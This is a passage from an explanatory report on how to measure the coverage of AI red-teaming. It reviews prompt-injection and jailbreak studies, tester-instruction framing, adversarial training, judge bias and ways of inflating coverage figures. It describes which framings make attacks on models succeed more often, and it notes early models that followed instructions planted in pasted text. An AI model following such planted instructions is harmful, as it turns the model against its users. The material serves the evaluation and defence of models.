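In both cases the broader search succeeded less often but in more ways. The *AutoPI* result is partly circular, because the paper uses the same taxonomy to guide the attacks and to count them. In equal samples of 98 successes, the broad search still covered the most techniques, but its lead was small (an average of 22.9, against 20.4 for the best rival program). On the diversity measure that uses no taxonomy, the broad search led on scenarios that a standard attack hadn't already broken. Over all scenarios, the rival matched the broad search on one version of the measure and beat it on another.

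### How specific should a cell's description be?

The way a red team describes a cell to its testers also affects what they find in it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some testers were asked to make the AI behave badly in any way they could, while others were given one risk and a list of its subcategories. Some instructions did not define what counted as harmful.

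The researchers then ran a simulation that varied only the instructions. They took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the specific version added one means of causing it.

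This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them for use against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Of these, 20,812 produced usable results, and another model judged whether they had succeeded.

| Kind of harm | Broad instructions | Middle level | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
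| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the broad and specific instructions both drew out more harm than the middle level, but the rise from the middle level to the specific level came entirely from psychological harm. For physical and autonomy harm, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. One likely reason is that naming a severe harm triggers refusals in a model with strong safeguards. Against GLM-5.2, any instruction narrower than "physical harm" cut the success rate from 13.9 percent to about 5 percent. Another likely reason is that a narrow target leaves the attacker less room to search. Against Mistral-7B-v0.1, the success rate for autonomy harm fell from 23.8 percent with broad instructions to 9.7 percent with specific ones.

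Other features of the instructions had larger effects than the level of detail. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm (15.1 percent) than when they didn't (18.7 percent). Attacks also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary that may prompt a refusal.

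The evidence on definitions and examples is weaker than the evidence on detail. The researchers controlled the level of detail, but the definitions and examples came with the original five sets of instructions, so some other difference between those sets could explain the result. The attackers were also language models, and people may respond differently. The main patterns still held when a more advanced model wrote the attacks and when one was the target.

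The study doesn't quite support describing the cells of a facet scheme more broadly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they revealed. A broad instruction lets the attacker pick an easy target, which raises the success rate and may leave the harder cells untested.

A reasonable compromise is to give testers the full cell for some attempts and only two or three of its values for others, then label each request by what the tester asked for. Suppose a cell describes a fraudster who wants a voice model to reassure an 80-year-old woman who has already sent money. One tester could get all six values, which makes sure that somebody tests the cell. Another could get just "a call to someone who has already paid", which leaves room to find an approach that works. The team should use the same mix for every cell, because otherwise a difference between two cells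 may come from their descriptions.

The result on definitions matters because a facet scheme's scope notes are definitions. A team could give the notes only to the people who label requests and give testers an example instead. But testers without scope notes may write requests that belong in neighbouring cells, so this is worth trying on a random half of the cells first.

### Does training on a wider range of attacks help?

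Developers often reuse successful attacks as training data, so a narrow set of attacks could leave a model with narrow defences. *AutoPI* gathers evidence for this view. Its most specific figure comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which He, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a set of attacks that included many written by another model. The generated attacks clustered around two templates. Attacks from one unseen family succeeded 25.7 percent of the time before the training and 30.7 percent after it.

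That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages correspond to 129 and 108 of 420 test cases and chance may explain the rise. The average success rate across the five families of attack used for testing fell from 33.3 to 19.6 percent. Much of that fall may come from two of the families, which use the templates on which the generated attacks had clustered. Narrow training seems to have helped on average but not against every family. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 61.9 to 49.5 percent.

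He, Wang and colleagues also tested variety more directly. They ran the attacking model with and without a reward for trying new strategies, and trained a fresh copy of the defending model on each batch of attacks. Over five batches, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 20 to 25 percent without the reward and fell from 50 to 20 percent with it. The trends suggest that variety helps, but the run with the reward started with a much higher success rate and ended only five points below the other.

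OpenAI had a similar problem when it built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many defenders with different strengths made its attacks more varied.

The researchers then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but held back some datasets, all of agentic coding, and the strongest half of a set of attacks. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out test, and 89 percent in the best case. These results show that training can carry over to unfamiliar attacks, but not how much the variety of attacks contributed, because GPT-5.6 also differed from earlier models in other ways.

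The most relevant of the other studies that *AutoPI* cites found that models trained on a wider range of jailbreaking skills resisted unseen attacks better, with the amount of training data held constant. *AutoPI* also describes a case at Anthropic in which a gap in training caused a weakness in the model. Early versions learned to recognise planted instructions in tool output, but became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted.

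Training on varied attacks therefore seems likely to help. This doesn't establish that raising *scheme coverage* makes a model more robust, and *AutoPI* didn't test that by training a model on its own broad set of attacks. Most of the evidence concerns variety in how attackers construct an attack, and little of it shows whether training on more kinds of victim, channel or stage would help.

Developers also train mainly on attacks that worked, but scheme coverage includes requests the model refused. A team could double its coverage with requests the model already refuses and add very little to the training data.

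### Can an outsider compare two models?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the estimates must be accurate. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

Comparing red teams' success rates can mislead when the teams allow different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model a set of prompts with no jailbreak added and sampled 50 replies to each. For 83 percent of the prompts, their judge marked at least one reply as a success. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, with a different judge but a similar number of tries. Much of the apparent power of those methods may therefore come from repeated tries.

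A comparison can also fail because the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and an automated judge is right about 80 percent of each model's answers. The measured rates can still differ:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
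| Harmless answers that it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model A looks safer, but only the judge's errors differ.

Two coverage figures are comparable only if the teams used the same version of the same scheme, the same *t*, and the same rule for when a combination counts as covered. The scheme's level of detail alone can change the figure substantially. In *AutoPI*, a single set of successful attacks against Qwen3.6-35B covered all six of the taxonomy's broad classes (100 percent), 31 of 34 techniques (91 percent) and 78 of 132 sub-techniques (59 percent).

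Teams with different schemes can sometimes solve this by relabelling their tests with a shared set of broader values, as the marketplace and the dating app could do with the fraud scheme, but only if they kept the tests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that comparison problems are often impossible to fix afterwards unless researchers logged their experiments in great detail.

Coverage doesn't measure safety, even under a shared scheme. If an evaluator sends the same requests to two models, coverage is the same for both, but the models differ in how often they fail in each cell. An outsider should therefore compare those failure rates and use coverage to judge how broad the comparison is. If one model fails 2 percent of attempts in a test that covers 95 percent of pairs, and another fails 2 percent in a test that covers 40 percent, the first model's test was broader but not necessarily harder.

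Failure rates are also hard to compare if teams gave their testers different instructions. In the study of instructions, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. The kind of harm a company asks its testers to look for may therefore affect the failure rate nearly as much as the model they test.

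The choice of measure can also change how defences rank. According to *AutoPI*, the *ASPIRE* researchers tested three defences, and the one that lowered the success rate most removed 12.5 percent of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8 percent.

### How can a team inflate its coverage?

The easiest way to raise a coverage figure is to fill cells with weak attempts. A team could write 3,840 openly criminal requests, have the model refuse them all, and report full coverage with no failures, even though most real fraudsters would word their requests more carefully.

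A team can also change the denominator. Suppose it has tested every cell of the fraud scheme that involves a private message or a call, but none that involves a public post or an in-person meeting. For simplicity, the table counts every cell as possible at the start.

| What the team does | Cells tested | Cells in the scheme | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the scheme as it stands | 1,920 | 3,840 | 50% |
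| Declares all in-person fraud impossible for a chat model | 1,920 | 2,880 | 67% |
| Merges the four channels into "written" and "spoken" | 1,920 | 1,920 | 100% |

Merging categories can double coverage without any new requests. Pair coverage is harder to inflate this way, but merging the channels would still raise it from 83 to 100 percent. A team under pressure may sincerely decide that public posts and private messages are similar enough to merge, especially if the company requires a minimum coverage before it releases a model.

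Publishing the scheme before testing starts makes it harder to change the denominator. If the team later merges values or excludes cells, it should also report the coverage figure under the old version. Someone outside the team should approve the exclusions and relabel a random sample of requests.

To identify weak attempts, the team can send the same requests to a model with few safeguards. If a request produces nothing harmful even there, it probably wasn't a serious test of its cell. If only 1,200 of the 3,840 requests work on that model, the team should report, alongside the 100 percent coverage figure, that 31 percent of cells have a test known to be capable of succeeding. The check can mistake a serious test for a weak one, because the model may lack the ability to do what some requests ask.

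*AutoPI* argues that coverage of a taxonomy is harder to game than measures based on wording or similarity of meaning, which attackers can inflate with trivial edits such as changing capital letters. That seems right for *AutoPI*, which uses a published taxonomy and labels every attack afterwards with the same procedure. The argument is weaker when one team writes the scheme, the tests and the labels. Even in *AutoPI*, an attack that combines several techniques gets several labels, which favours programs that write complicated attacks. A measure that doesn't use the scheme, such as *RACC*, is a useful second check.

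### What should a coverage report disclose?

A reader needs at least seven pieces of information to interpret a coverage figure. The table's example is a hypothetical report on the fraud scheme, for a team that used the 25 requests covering every pair.

| What to disclose | Example | What it helps a reader notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme and version | Fraud scheme, version 2, published before testing | Values that the team merged or dropped |
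| Exclusions, with reasons | 144 of 3,840 cells, because a chat model can't act in person | Cells excluded for convenience |
| *t* | All 239 pairs (100%), but 25 of 3,696 valid cells (0.7%) | A flattering choice of *t* |
| Attempts per cell | 20 in each of the 25 cells tested | Conclusions that rest on a single refusal |
| Label agreement | Two people agreed on all six labels for 46 of 50 requests | Requests counted in the wrong cell |
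| Severity weights | None | Weights chosen to suit the results |
| Incidents outside the scheme | 30 of 200 held-out reports (15%) | Harms that the scheme can't describe |

The coverage figure should appear with the share of held-out incidents that fit the scheme, as in "100 percent of pairs, in a scheme that fits 85 percent of held-out incidents". Multiplying the two numbers doesn't give the share of real fraud tested, because one is a percentage of pairs of values and the other is a percentage of incidents.

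The report should also include the instructions that testers received. If the exact wording could help attackers, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* recommends describing the instructions' features instead, such as their length, how specific they were, and whether they contained examples or definitions. If the report compares failure rates, it should give the judge's error rates for each model separately, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

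A list of results by cell would be even more useful. *ASPIRE* produces a map that separates confirmed vulnerabilities from partial successes, failed attempts and untested combinations. When an attempt fails, He, Mitra and colleagues record where the attack stalled, as a guide to further testing, rather than treating the failure as proof of security.

Current industry guidance overlaps with parts of this list. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, divides an exercise into eight phases, from planning and mapping the attack surface to reporting and repair, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the draft released for public comment rated the severity of findings on a consistent scale and included metrics such as the attack success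 rate, the false-positive rate, recall (the share of real problems that a test catches) and pass@k (usually the chance of at least one success in *k* tries).

Pass@k requires a team to state its number of tries, and a severity scale could supply the weights. None of the four metrics NeuralTrust names measures the share of a scheme that the tests reached. Recall comes closest to scheme completeness, but calculating it requires a list of known problems, and no team has one for a whole harm domain. NeuralTrust reports that testers already use threat taxonomies in the mapping phase to turn a map of the system into a test plan, so that phase may be the best place to add a facet scheme.
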